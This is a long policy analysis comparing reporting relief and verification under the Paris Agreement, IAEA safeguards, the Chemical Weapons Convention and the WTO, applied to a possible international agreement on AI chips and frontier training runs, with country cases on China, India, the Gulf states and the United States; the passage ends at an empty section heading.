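Under the Paris Agreement, a developing country can decline a visit from reviewers, and the loss is modest because they would not have inspected power stations anyway. If a country could decline visits under an AI agreement, inspectors would lose their only direct count of the chips. They also could not confirm that the machines work, install their own monitoring devices, or take records from the site without going through the government.

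Visits alone would rarely catch a run in progress. An inspector who visits on one random day a year has an 8 percent chance of arriving during a 29-day run, or about 3 percent if the chips are GB300s. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates inspections as usable now but notes that they take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspections are mainly useful for making other evidence trustworthy.

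A count on site can reveal a gap that import records alone would not. According to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. Epoch AI puts the 50,000 chips at about 111,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete the example run in 26 days.

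Avellar and Grunewald rate several substitutes for a visit as tools of export control. They rate checks of shipping documents as low in effectiveness and remote video inspections as medium. They rate two methods as highly as a visit: timing a chip's replies, and asking the owner at short notice to send back certain chips, which shows that the owner still has them. Both methods need the owner's cooperation, and although they can confirm the location of chips that inspectors already know about, they don't reveal what the chips have been computing.

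### Longer reply times

The Paris Agreement gives developing countries three weeks instead of two to answer reviewers' requests, and three months instead of one to comment on a draft report. Emissions reviewers lose little by waiting, because the year they are reviewing is long over.

In three months, 100,000 H100s could complete three runs of 10²⁶ operations, and 100,000 GB300s could complete nine. Even 10,000 GB300s would nearly finish one. If inspectors asked about a suspicious data center and the state took its full three months to answer, the run that prompted the question could already be over.

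The extra week for answering reviewers would give 100,000 H100s time to do about a quarter of a training run, and 100,000 GB300s time to do about three-quarters. Even the ordinary two weeks are too long, because 100,000 GB300s could finish the run in nine days. MIRI's draft treaty sets a 24-hour limit for challenge inspections, which is enough time for 100,000 H100s to do 3.5 percent of the run, or for 100,000 GB300s to do about 11 percent.

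How much inspectors lose by waiting for an answer depends on what the chips do in the meantime. The state gains nothing by taking three months to reply if inspectors have working monitors at the site or the operator has switched the machines off. Delay also matters less for comments on a finished report about last year's records than for answers about a site that is running now. Satellite images and power data can show whether the site stays busy, but they can't replace the state's answer.

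### Where relief does little harm

Some declarations would serve purposes other than catching violations. Governments might want national figures for data centers' electricity use, or for growth in computing power over a decade, to plan their grids or study the economy. Three-year-old data are good enough for that. Excusing countries from reporting on past years would also be mostly harmless. Few chips from ten years ago have any role in frontier training, so a country could skip the AI equivalent of its 1990 emissions inventory. Inspectors would still need a reliable count of the chips it holds when the agreement begins.

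Countries with few chips are another good case for relief. A country with 1,000 H100s in total could not carry out the example run in a reasonable time, whatever it failed to report. Exempting it would help verification by freeing scarce inspectors for other work. Avellar and Grunewald recommend keeping site visits for high-risk exports and using cheaper checks elsewhere. The exemption would not be safe forever, because algorithmic progress would let the same 1,000 chips do more within three years.

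If suppliers' records were complete, inspectors could track a country's chips from the factory, and a late or patchy register from that country would hinder them much less. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors follow every new chip into a monitored data center under an agreement, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts. They think such tracking is feasible because so few companies make the essential parts and machines. Three firms produce the fast memory that AI chips use, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits.

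Today's records of AI chips are incomplete. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips provide about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Epoch assumes that investigators have detected about a quarter of diverted chips, with a range from 10 to 80 percent. Huawei's chips, about 6 percent of those sold worldwide in 2025, come from a separate manufacturing chain. Tracking chips at the source would therefore justify relief sooner for a country that imports all its chips from cooperating suppliers than for one that makes its own. Even with perfect tracking, the importing country would still have to declare its training runs, because tracking would cover only chips.

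### Ranking the reliefs by harm

The ranking below assumes a country with about a million AI chips and an agreement meant to catch runs of 10²⁶ operations before they finish.

| Relief, most harmful first | Effect in the example | Best substitute evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data three years old | Register lists about 6 percent of current computing power; inspectors learn of runs years after they end | Satellites and sales for chips; almost none for runs |
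| Leaving out runs or types of chip | Inspectors have no declaration to check | Sales for chips; whistleblowers and intelligence for runs |
| No site visits | Nobody confirms the count or installs monitors | Timed replies and return requests, for listed chips only |
| Exemption of 1 percent | 10,000 chips, enough for a run in 94 to 290 days | Weak, because small sites are hard to see |
| National totals without sites or chip types | Capacity uncertain by a factor of three; no list of places to visit | Satellites, power data and sales |
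| Three months to reply | Three to nine runs on 100,000 chips if they keep working | Monitors already on site |
| Fixed exemption of 1,000 H100-equivalents in total | Eight years for one run | Rarely needed at first |
| No data for early years | Little, if inspectors count the opening stock | Old sales records |

The top two kinds of relief are close. The lag ranks first because it affects every declaration at once and, in a fast-growing industry, leaves out more chips than any plausible list of exemptions would. But leaving out training runs altogether would be worse than reporting them late, because a late report can still expose a violation and justify a penalty.

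The ranking of reply times is the least certain. A three-month reply period belongs near the bottom of the table if the chips have reliable monitors, but near the top if they don't, because the state could then finish the activity inspectors were asking about before it had to reply.

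## Whether a frontier AI power could claim relief

Few countries besides the United States and China could come near the million chips assumed in that ranking. Those two have plenty of engineers and only a modest number of large sites to count, so a claim that they lack the capacity to report would sound weak. It could still succeed if nobody is allowed to question it, as happened with China's climate report, and a government could also give other reasons for reporting less.

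### Development, capacity and secrecy

A state could ask for relief because it is a developing country, because it cannot compile the information, or because it wants to keep the information secret. Development status depends on a country's income or on which list it belongs to. Capacity depends on whether officials can get the figures, so even a rich country might lack it if its statistics office is weak. A government usually has to have a figure before it can withhold it, so a state that claimed both incapacity and secrecy for the same figure would undermine its own case.

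To qualify for relief under the Paris flexibility rules, a country must be both developing and short of capacity, though in practice nobody tests either condition. In principle, a developing country with enough capacity does not qualify. A developed country that is short of staff does not qualify either, but it gets small allowances, such as using a simpler method for a major emissions source if it documents why.

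Business and military secrets come under separate confidentiality rules, which any member can use. Reviewers still see the confidential information a country gives them, and the UNFCCC rules require them to keep it secret even after the review ends. Flexibility, by contrast, can excuse a country from producing the figure at all.

If an AI agreement copied the Paris wording, China could claim relief for lack of capacity and the United States could not. Going by the 1992 lists, South Korea, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) could claim it too. The United States would be unlikely to sign such an agreement, so China would probably have to show that it actually lacks capacity.

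### The case for China

China is well established as a developing country at the UN, where it usually negotiates alongside the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries. Its output per head was about $13,000 in 2024, less than a sixth of the American figure. It also presents itself as a developing country in discussions of AI. Zhang (2025), in *China stresses commitment to promoting AI governance*, reported that China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, promised to protect developing countries' right to develop and use AI "on an equal footing". In 2023, SIIS, a foreign policy think tank in Shanghai, described China as both an important part of the global AI landscape and a source of developing-country experience. Both descriptions are fair, but output per head is a poor guide to whether a central ministry can count a few hundred data centers.

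The administrative argument is better. Beijing writes the rules, but local offices apply many of them, and local governments compete to attract data centers. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how treaties might fail, argues that Chinese regulators can lack the independence, power or incentives to uphold national law consistently, let alone a treaty. As a counterexample, it notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civil nuclear sites in China and works with Chinese bodies that sit within Party-led ministries. As a recognized nuclear-weapon state, China chose which sites to offer, so the example shows that Chinese agencies can work with inspectors at sites their government has agreed to open, but not that they could find every site in the country.

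Smuggled chips are probably the most serious practical difficulty. If Epoch AI is right that they supply about a third of China's AI computing power, many owners have a reason not to disclose what they hold. A government in that position could honestly say that its first register was incomplete.

China could also argue that a country held back by foreign controls should not have to disclose as much as the country that imposes them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. By the estimate cited earlier, it has gained about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022. Other governments might sympathize, but this is an argument about fairness, not about China's capacity to report, since having fewer chips makes them easier to count.

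China's strongest objection to full declarations is that they would help Washington tighten its export controls. A chipmaker can often trace a serial number to the first buyer, so a list of the Nvidia chips in Chinese data centers would help American investigators find the distributors that supplied them. A count of Huawei's chips would reveal roughly how many working chips Chinese factories produce, and therefore how effective the controls on chipmaking machines are. These fears are reasonable, but they are reasons for secrecy. A government might prefer to call them a lack of capacity, but outside experts could not relieve them by training Chinese officials to report.

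### What the Chinese state already collects

China would struggle to claim that it lacks the capacity to report, given its own description of its AI industry. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) calls the country "a global leader in AI development", with more than 6,200 AI companies and core industries worth over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025. Moonshot, one of those companies, has released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Few of the 6,200 companies could train a model near that size, so a declaration of frontier training runs would involve only a few firms.

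China's government has also long required AI companies to report to it. *Can China's Artificial Intelligence governance experience travel?*, published by Pakistan's state news agency, APP, describes China's domestic AI rules as larger in scale than any other country has attempted. The texts of those rules show what companies report to the state.

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. Providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people must register within ten working days of launch. They must file their name, the form of the service, its field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and the text they propose to publish. The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply the same duty to generative services that could have that kind of influence, such as chatbots and image generators, and also require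 a security assessment. If regulators ask, a provider must explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its rules for labeling the data, and how the algorithm works. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, counted 346 registered generative AI services at the end of March 2025.

Neither set of rules requires a developer to state how many chips it used, how many operations the training took or when the run began. The 2023 measures also exempt models that a developer does not offer to the public in mainland China. This is a large gap for an AI agreement, because a laboratory can train and use a powerful model internally without registering it.

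The security assessment would not fill the gap, because it mostly concerns banned or harmful content. Under a technical document from February 2024, developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and a model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should not answer. Inspectors who wanted to know whether a model could plan a cyberattack or evade human control would probably learn little from the results.

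Other parts of the government track computing capacity. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology reported that at the end of June 2025 China's data centers had 10.85 million standard racks and 788 exaflops of AI computing power. An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second, so, if the ministry counts at the same precision as the H100 figure used here:

788 × 10¹⁸ operations per second ÷ 10¹⁵ operations per second per H100 ≈ 790,000 H100s

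China already publishes a national total, though it may be incomplete. Epoch AI's median estimates for smuggled chips imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Six months of growth would explain part of the difference from the ministry's figure. The ministry may also define AI computing power more narrowly, or miss chips that their owners don't want to report.

In a May 2025 plan, the same ministry called for standard identifiers for computing resources, so that customers could find and rent capacity across the country. It aimed to connect public computing power in this way by 2028. An identifier for a pool of rentable computing power is much less detailed than a serial number for each chip, but it would give officials a list of operators to start from.

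Energy rules may provide the best records of sites. Under measures China issued in 2023, construction projects generally need an energy review first if they will use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. That is a steady load of about 570 kilowatts, or roughly 570 H100s at the usual 10 megawatts per 10,000 chips. So provincial or local officials should have files on most new data centers above this threshold, including ones far too small for satellites to detect reliably.

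| Declaration | What Chinese authorities already have | What they would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Large sites and power | Energy reviews, rack counts, utility records | One national list drawn from local files |
| Chip stocks | National totals of computing power | Chip types and serial numbers, including smuggled chips |
| Training runs | Training data and methods of registered services, on request | Operations, dates and locations, and any report on unreleased models |
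| Safety tests | Security assessments, mainly of content | Tests of dangerous capabilities |

On this evidence, China could not credibly claim to be unable to list its large data centers. It has a fair case for extra time to build a chip register, because it would have to survey private owners, some of whom would hide their chips. The state does not seem to collect figures on training runs routinely, but the developers have them, and a regulator that registered 346 services within 20 months could collect them from the few companies able to carry out a run of 10²⁶ operations.

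### What China has said about AI governance

The fullest official statement of China's position is the *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which the foreign ministry published on July 26, 2025. Several of its 13 points would support a reporting system, including risk tests for AI, shared information about safety threats, "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment" and a unified standard for measuring computing power. The plan also calls for "categorized and tiered management", which in context means stricter rules for riskier AI. It does not propose tiers of countries.

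In point 11, the most useful one for a future claim, China calls for a system of digital governance that respects national sovereignty and "developmental differences". A negotiator could use those words to argue for lighter duties, much as the Paris rules grew out of "common but differentiated responsibilities". The next point weakens that argument, because it urges "leading countries in AI" to help developing countries with infrastructure, laboratories and training, and China has since acted as one of the leading countries.

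Chinese officials spoke in similar terms at three events in July 2026. Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026) reported that Jia Guide, China's ambassador in Geneva, defined digital sovereignty at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance there as a country's right to choose AI products without having to take sides. Jia also called China a pioneer in AI capacity-building. Eleven days later, in his Shanghai speech *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and promised 30 countries the use of a Chinese weather warning system. He called China "a responsible major country", omitting the word "developing" that Chinese leaders often include in the phrase. On the same day, the government released a plan for international AI cooperation that includes wider access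 to computing power, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

The conference's chair also issued a statement that raised the grievances of poorer countries. In the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (Beijing Review, 2026), the participants call for urgent action on the uneven distribution of resources and the "unfair distribution of power" in AI, and stress capacity-building as the remedy.

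The third event was the founding of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. Ministers and officials from 29 countries signed its agreement in Shanghai on July 16, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more members then joined, bringing the total to 37, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. Members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities.

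WAICO has no inspectors and no evident power to demand reports. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, says its functions include matching supply with demand, building capacity, coordinating rules and standards, and supporting open-source development. Its agreement covers only civilian AI, so members' military systems are outside its scope. Differences in development count in one place, members' dues, which may reflect their economic level and ability to pay.

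Magliveras thinks WAICO could still produce binding rules, perhaps as principles or guidelines, and that the UN would find them hard to ignore. If WAICO drafted reporting duties, nearly every member except China could plausibly claim that they lack capacity. China might then write generous relief into the text for the other members' sake and decide later whether to use it itself.

There is no known Chinese request for lighter AI reporting in these statements or others. That is weak evidence of what China would do, because no agreement yet obliges it to declare anything about its AI, so it has had no need to seek relief. Its role as a donor does not rule out a claim either, since China trains other countries' officials in climate reporting while using the Paris Agreement's relief itself.

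Some of China's statements would make a request for relief awkward. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official remarks on AI risk, including a call to test AI throughout its life cycle so that humans can "press the stop button at critical moments". In another, Li Qiang asks for a global framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible". A state that took that position and then offered three-year-old data on its chips could expect to be asked why the data was so old. But diplomats tolerate such inconsistencies, and none of these remarks commits China to reporting anything.

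### The 2025 statement on trade

China has given up claims to new special treatment in one other field, trade. On September 23, 2025, on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly, Li Qiang announced that China would not seek "any new special and differential treatment" in current or future talks at the World Trade Organization (WTO), as Xinhua's *China will not seek new special, differential treatment in WTO negotiations* (2025) reported.

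The WTO's system resembles the Paris Agreement's. In *China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country*, Hannes Lenk, a trade adviser writing for Sweden's trade agency, explains that WTO agreements do not define a developing country, so members declare their own status. The status can bring longer deadlines, lighter commitments and technical help. There are about 150 such provisions, according to The Standard's *China will not seek new WTO special and differential treatment*.

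Li's announcement covered only new special treatment, so China kept whatever it already had under existing agreements. It applied only to the WTO, so it had no effect on climate reporting. China also continued to call itself a developing country. Li described it as a "responsible major developing country", and Xinhua's *China's decision not to seek new special treatment at WTO* (2025) reports that a diplomat at its WTO mission presented the decision the next day as the commitment of "a major developing country". Lenk concludes that China can no longer demand weaker obligations in new agreements. That is probably right politically, though a premier's speech is easier to reverse than a treaty.

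China also gave up fairly little with this concession. When it joined the WTO in 2001, it accepted stricter terms than other developing members on several points, including a lower ceiling on some farm subsidies.

The statement is still a useful precedent for an AI agreement. In trade, China kept its old privileges and gave up new ones. An AI agreement would have no old privileges to keep, so if China followed the same policy there, it would ask for none. Other governments could press that point in negotiations, and China could answer that its trade policy does not bind it elsewhere. China might also accept full duties while insisting that the preamble include the words "developing country". This wording would not hinder inspectors as long as no right to relief depended on the label.

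### India and the Gulf states

India has a stronger claim than China to developing-country status, with output per head of under $3,000. At the AI summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026, participants declared that AI's promise is best realized "only when its benefits are shared by humanity", according to India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). That is a general statement about access, and no Indian request for lighter AI reporting is publicly known either. But India would probably want a relief clause even if China did not. It has long defended special treatment for developing countries in trade and climate talks, and its first climate report under the Paris rules came 16 months late.

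India has enough AI chips to matter, despite its low income. In 2025 the government said that its subsidized computing program had secured about 38,000 of them. If all were H100s in one cluster, they could complete the example run of 10²⁶ operations in about 76 days. But they are a mix of types, spread among several private providers, and could not easily work together. The program also weakens any claim that India lacks the capacity to report, at least for those chips, because the government should know what it is paying for.

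The climate lists class the UAE and Saudi Arabia as developing countries, but both are rich and are building very large data centers. The first phase of the campus planned in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI and other American companies is due to draw 1 gigawatt. At the usual ratio of about 1 kilowatt per chip, that would power about a million H100s, enough to complete the example training run in three days. A clause that gave reporting relief to every developing country would cover that campus.

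These states depend on imported American chips, so the US government can set conditions. It has recently relaxed its limits on sales to the UAE, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. A Gulf government would find it hard to claim that it had no data on chip numbers, because suppliers have records and some licensed sites must keep inventory logs. But an American tenant might refuse to tell its host what it was training. The host could then truthfully report that it did not know, and only the tenant's own government could supply the information. Neither country appears in SESEC's list of WAICO members, though their neighbor Oman does.

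### Secrecy and the United States

The United States is the country most likely to seek some kind of relief, and it would do so on grounds of secrecy. It could not call itself a developing country, and it could hardly claim to lack people able to count chips, since most leading AI developers are based there. It has made no formal claim, for the same reason that China has not. But its government has been wary of international oversight. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI.

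American agencies also use AI from the same developers as the public. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A company may adapt a commercial model for classified work, or run commercial and classified work in the same region, so officials could argue that a full declaration of its chips and training runs would expose military secrets. The companies would add that rivals could learn from their code, data and the timing of their runs. These arguments are plausible, but a government that wanted to hide a forbidden run would also make them.

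Under the Paris Agreement, reviewers may see confidential information but must keep it secret. That works reasonably well for the output of a cement plant, but it would not be enough for AI. In an agreement between the United States and China, the people best qualified to review an American training run might include Chinese engineers, who would remember any useful method they read about. Both sides would therefore want to keep some information from the inspectors as well as from the public.

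China would surely claim the same protection. It has its own military AI programs and chip supply lines to protect, even though Xi called in his July speech for opposing "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a familiar Chinese complaint about American export controls. A broad national security exemption would be more dangerous than most of the relief the Paris rules allow. It would let either government label a site with 100,000 H100s as military and leave it out of its declaration, and that site could finish the example run in 29 days. An agreement that refused China relief for incapacity but kept such an exemption would let both countries hide their most important sites.

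## How other treaties decide who may report less

Most older treaties base reporting relief on something outsiders can count, such as kilograms of plutonium, tonnes of a chemical or a share of world trade, rather than on a country's ability to report. The nuclear system also favors five countries because they had tested nuclear weapons before 1967. This treatment is closer to the security exemption that the United States or China might want for AI.

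### Countries with little nuclear material

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 bars all but five of its members from having nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that the others use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Under this system, known as safeguards, each state reports its nuclear material and inspectors verify the reports. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications and had nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

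The IAEA offers a "small quantities protocol" to the many countries that have no reactor and hold little nuclear material. The protocol suspends most of the detailed safeguards procedures. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Guide for States with Small Quantities Protocols* (2013), the protocol is meant to reduce the burden on these states while keeping the system sound.

Under the original 1974 text, a state had to meet two conditions. It could have no nuclear material in a "facility", such as a reactor or a fuel plant, and its total holdings had to stay under fixed limits. The main limits are 1 kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined, 10 tonnes of natural uranium and 20 tonnes of thorium. Low-enriched uranium counts towards the first limit at less than its full weight.

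A "significant quantity" is the IAEA's term for the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a bomb. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms, eight times the limit. For natural uranium it is 10 tonnes, the same as the limit. But a state can't make a bomb from natural uranium without a reactor or an enrichment plant, and running either would end its right to the protocol.

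These limits are sensible, but the original protocol also suspended the means of checking them. A state did not have to send the IAEA an opening inventory of its nuclear material, and the IAEA could not send inspectors. A government could say it held less than a kilogram of plutonium, and the agency had to accept that. In practice, states came close to deciding for themselves whether they qualified, as they do under the Paris rules, even though the protocol set numerical limits.

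The IAEA's secretariat began trying to fix this in February 2005, when 76 states had small quantities protocols in force. Saudi Arabia signed one that June, three days into a board meeting discussing the problem. *IAEA Board Seeks Strengthened Safeguards* (2005) notes that the agency was investigating Saudi Arabia, among other countries, as a possible customer of the smuggling network run by Pakistani nuclear official Abdul Qadeer Khan. The US Congress's audit office, the GAO, recommended that the State Department work with the IAEA to consider reducing or eliminating these protocols.

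The board kept the protocol but changed its terms on September 20, 2005. The IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006) sets out the changes:

- A state that has a nuclear facility, or has decided to build one, no longer qualifies.
- Every state must submit an initial report on its nuclear material, and must give early notice of any facility it decides to build.
- The IAEA may inspect.

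The revised protocol still saves small states work. They can, for example, combine several kinds of report into one a year.

The board could not impose the new text on states that already had the old one, so each had to agree to the change, which has taken two decades. At the end of 2019, 32 states still had the original protocol, according to the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), a restricted document that later appeared online. By June 30, 2025, 13 still had it and 86 had the revised one, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

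Saudi Arabia kept the original protocol for most of that time, while it was building a small research reactor in Riyadh. In 2019 the IAEA made no inspections there and received no accounting reports. Under the original protocol, a state did not have to notify the agency until six months before it put nuclear material into a new facility. Saudi Arabia gave up the protocol in 2024.

The agency's one form of pressure is its yearly conclusion about each state's nuclear material, which it now refuses to draw for states with the original protocol. According to the IAEA, it drew conclusions for 175 of the 190 states under safeguards in 2024, and the other 15 had the original protocol. Paris reviewers can't similarly tell other governments that a country's relief has left them unable to judge its report.

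The 2019 report also shows that the lack of capacity is real. A quarter of the states with a small quantities protocol had no responsive contact person for safeguards. Of the 23 states that sent none of the annual declarations required by a further agreement, the additional protocol, 21 had small quantities protocols. Even among states with nuclear facilities, 20 had authorities with limited ability to check what operators told them. The IAEA mainly responds by helping states, including through a program called COMPASS that trains and equips national authorities, but it does not let a state with a reactor report less because its regulator is weak.

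An AI agreement could copy the basic design. Countries with few chips would have light duties, and full duties would begin once a government approved a large data center. An initial count would verify that a country has few chips. But the limit on chips would have to fall as algorithms improve, whereas the IAEA has used the same limit of 8 kilograms of plutonium for decades. A country with few chips can also train a model on rented chips abroad, so its chip stock is a weaker guide to what it can do than a plutonium stock is.

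In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined whether 24 of the IAEA's tools have AI counterparts. Krawec rates an itemized inventory of the hardware in each data center low for feasibility, because it needs a central body with the power to demand it. Krawec is more hopeful about voluntary reporting. Under the IAEA's voluntary scheme, states can report transactions too small for the compulsory rules, or report more often than they must. Such reports are a useful supplement to a threshold, but a state with something to hide is unlikely to volunteer them.

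### Inspecting by how fast a state could cheat

The IAEA also spends more effort on some states than on others with the same reporting duties. Its analysts identify the routes by which a state could obtain material for a bomb and estimate how long each would take. They class routes of up to two years as near term, two to five years as medium term, and more than five years as long term. The agency checks shorter routes and more sensitive materials more often and more intensively.

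By mid-2025 the agency had applied a refined version of this method to 45 states, and it had already concluded that all of them were using their nuclear material peacefully. For almost all of these states, the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell. The agency decides whether a state's technical abilities justify lighter inspection, and the state still reports as fully as before.

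The IAEA consulted 25 members of its board about its procedure for judging individual countries, and it used standard times for each technical step so that analysts would treat similar states alike. This answers much of the Paris argument that such judgments must be political. But the time bands would be useless for AI. Frontier training runs take only months, so every country with a large cluster would fall in the shortest band.

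### What the nuclear powers let inspectors see

The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the UK and the United States) to accept safeguards. They volunteered some civilian facilities to ease complaints that the treaty discriminates, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024*. China made its offer at the IAEA's annual conference in 1985 (Los Angeles Times, *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*). Its agreement took effect on September 18, 1989 (IAEA, *Accord du 20 septembre 1988*, 1989), more than two years before it joined the NPT.

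Each government lists the facilities it is willing to open, and the IAEA picks a few. The agency does not publish how many inspections it carries out in these countries, but a restricted report gives the figures for 2019.

| State | Facilities on offer | Selected by the IAEA | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 26 | 3 | 8 |
| France | 17 | 3 | 23 |
| Russia | 23 | 1 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 61 | 3 | 43 |
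| United States | 273 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 400 | 11 | 79 |

Brazil, with 23 facilities under safeguards, had 59 inspections that year, more than China, France, Russia and the United States combined. The British figures have not changed much since. The UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, reported in 2024 that the IAEA had designated four facilities and made 37 inspections.

The five states can also withdraw material from safeguards. The IAEA's yearly conclusion about them covers only material in the selected facilities, and the agency acknowledges that some of it may have been withdrawn as the agreements allow. In 2019 the agency reported no such withdrawals from the selected facilities in four of the five states. It did not list China among them, which implies that China had made at least one.

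The IAEA carries out few inspections in the nuclear-weapon states partly by choice, and the choice is reasonable. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't ban these states from having nuclear weapons, so counting the fuel at a Chinese power reactor can't reveal a violation of that ban. The inspections are mostly a gesture of fairness to the states that the ban covers.

The NPT system, which lets nuclear-weapon states choose which facilities to offer for inspection, would be a poor model for AI. Its safeguards exist to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, while an agreement on frontier training would exist largely to restrain the countries already at the frontier. If the United States and China could choose which data centers to offer, and withdraw them later, inspectors would have little to verify.

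Washington and Moscow checked each other's arsenals under separate treaties that put the same duties on both. The last of these, New START, required them to exchange data twice a year and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

China has never joined a treaty of that sort. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argues in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) that transparency about nuclear weapons should be voluntary and fit each country's conditions, and that the states with the largest arsenals should cut theirs first. It also opposes a single template for verifying disarmament. China could make the same security argument about AI as long as it has fewer chips than the United States.

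### Chemical plants below a certain tonnage

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for all its members, with no special tier for the most powerful. Thousands of ordinary factories make or use chemicals with possible military uses, so the convention exempts plants that handle less than certain amounts from reporting. It sorts chemicals into three "schedules" by how dangerous they are and how much legitimate industry uses them.

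| Chemicals | Yearly amount that requires a declaration | Yearly amount that allows routine inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2: BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kilogram | 10 kilograms |
| Schedule 2: two other toxic chemicals | 100 kilograms | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2: ingredients for weapons | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
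| Most other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Schedule 1 covers the warfare agents themselves, such as sarin and mustard gas. A country may hold no more than 1 tonne of these in total, for purposes such as medicine and testing protective gear. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine does not have to declare it.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, reporting relief depends on the plant, regardless of the government's income or staffing, so a small plant in Germany gets the same treatment as one in Ghana. For each declared plant, the government must report the past year's activity within 90 days of the year's end. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) need to give only 48 hours' notice before visiting a Schedule 2 plant. The OPCW made 241 industry inspections a year before the pandemic.

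The thresholds are low compared with a military stockpile. The United States declared nearly 28,000 tonnes of chemical agents and Russia about 40,000, so a plant that stayed just under a 1-tonne annual limit would need many thousands of years to supply either arsenal. The thresholds offer far less protection against terrorism. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with a few kilograms of impure sarin.

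The convention also provides a way to check sites below the thresholds. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's 41-member executive council can stop it. This power is formally much stronger than its equivalent in the MIRI draft for AI, which would let the United States or China block an inspection alone. But no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, even though inspectors found serious gaps in Syria's declarations after it joined in 2013. Governments may fear retaliation, or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

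Separate thresholds for declaring and inspecting would suit AI well, since a government could list many sites while inspectors visited only the larger ones. But the chemical limits apply to each plant separately, and that approach would work less well for AI. Pooling the output of 20 small chemical plants requires shipments, which can attract attention, whereas 20 small computing clusters can work together over fiber-optic cable if the developer accepts some loss of speed. The gap between an exempt amount and a dangerous one is also much narrower for AI. A few exempt clusters could together carry out a frontier training run, while a chemical warfare stockpile is thousands of times the 1-tonne limit.

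### More frequent reviews for larger traders

The WTO reviews every member's trade policies, and it reviews the largest traders most often. Since 2019 it has reviewed the four largest (counting the EU as one) every three years, the next 16 every five years, and the rest every seven, though the least developed countries can have longer. Before 2019 the intervals were two, four and six years. A member's rank depends on its share of world trade in a recent period, and it can't avoid more frequent reviews by calling itself a developing country.

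China, whose trade put it among the top four traders, had its first review in 2006 and its ninth in July 2024. Throughout those years it also claimed special treatment as a developing country, because eligibility depended on its own declaration and not on trade statistics.

Frequent reviews do not guarantee full answers, however. Each review uses a report by the government and another by the WTO's secretariat, and other members can ask questions. In 2024 the secretariat complained that it could not get a clear overall picture of China's financial support for important industries, including electric cars. Under the rules, the reviews are not meant to enforce members' obligations, so China faced no direct penalty for being vague.

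Ranking countries by computing power requires much less precise data than counting their chips. Even if Epoch AI's estimates of each country's computing power are badly off, the United States and China belong in the top group. An AI agreement could therefore assign heavier duties before any country had submitted a reliable declaration. The WTO's timetable, however, would not suit an AI agreement, because a developer could complete dozens of training runs between two reviews, and a discussion of national policy every three years would reveal none of them.

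### Later deadlines, same yearly data

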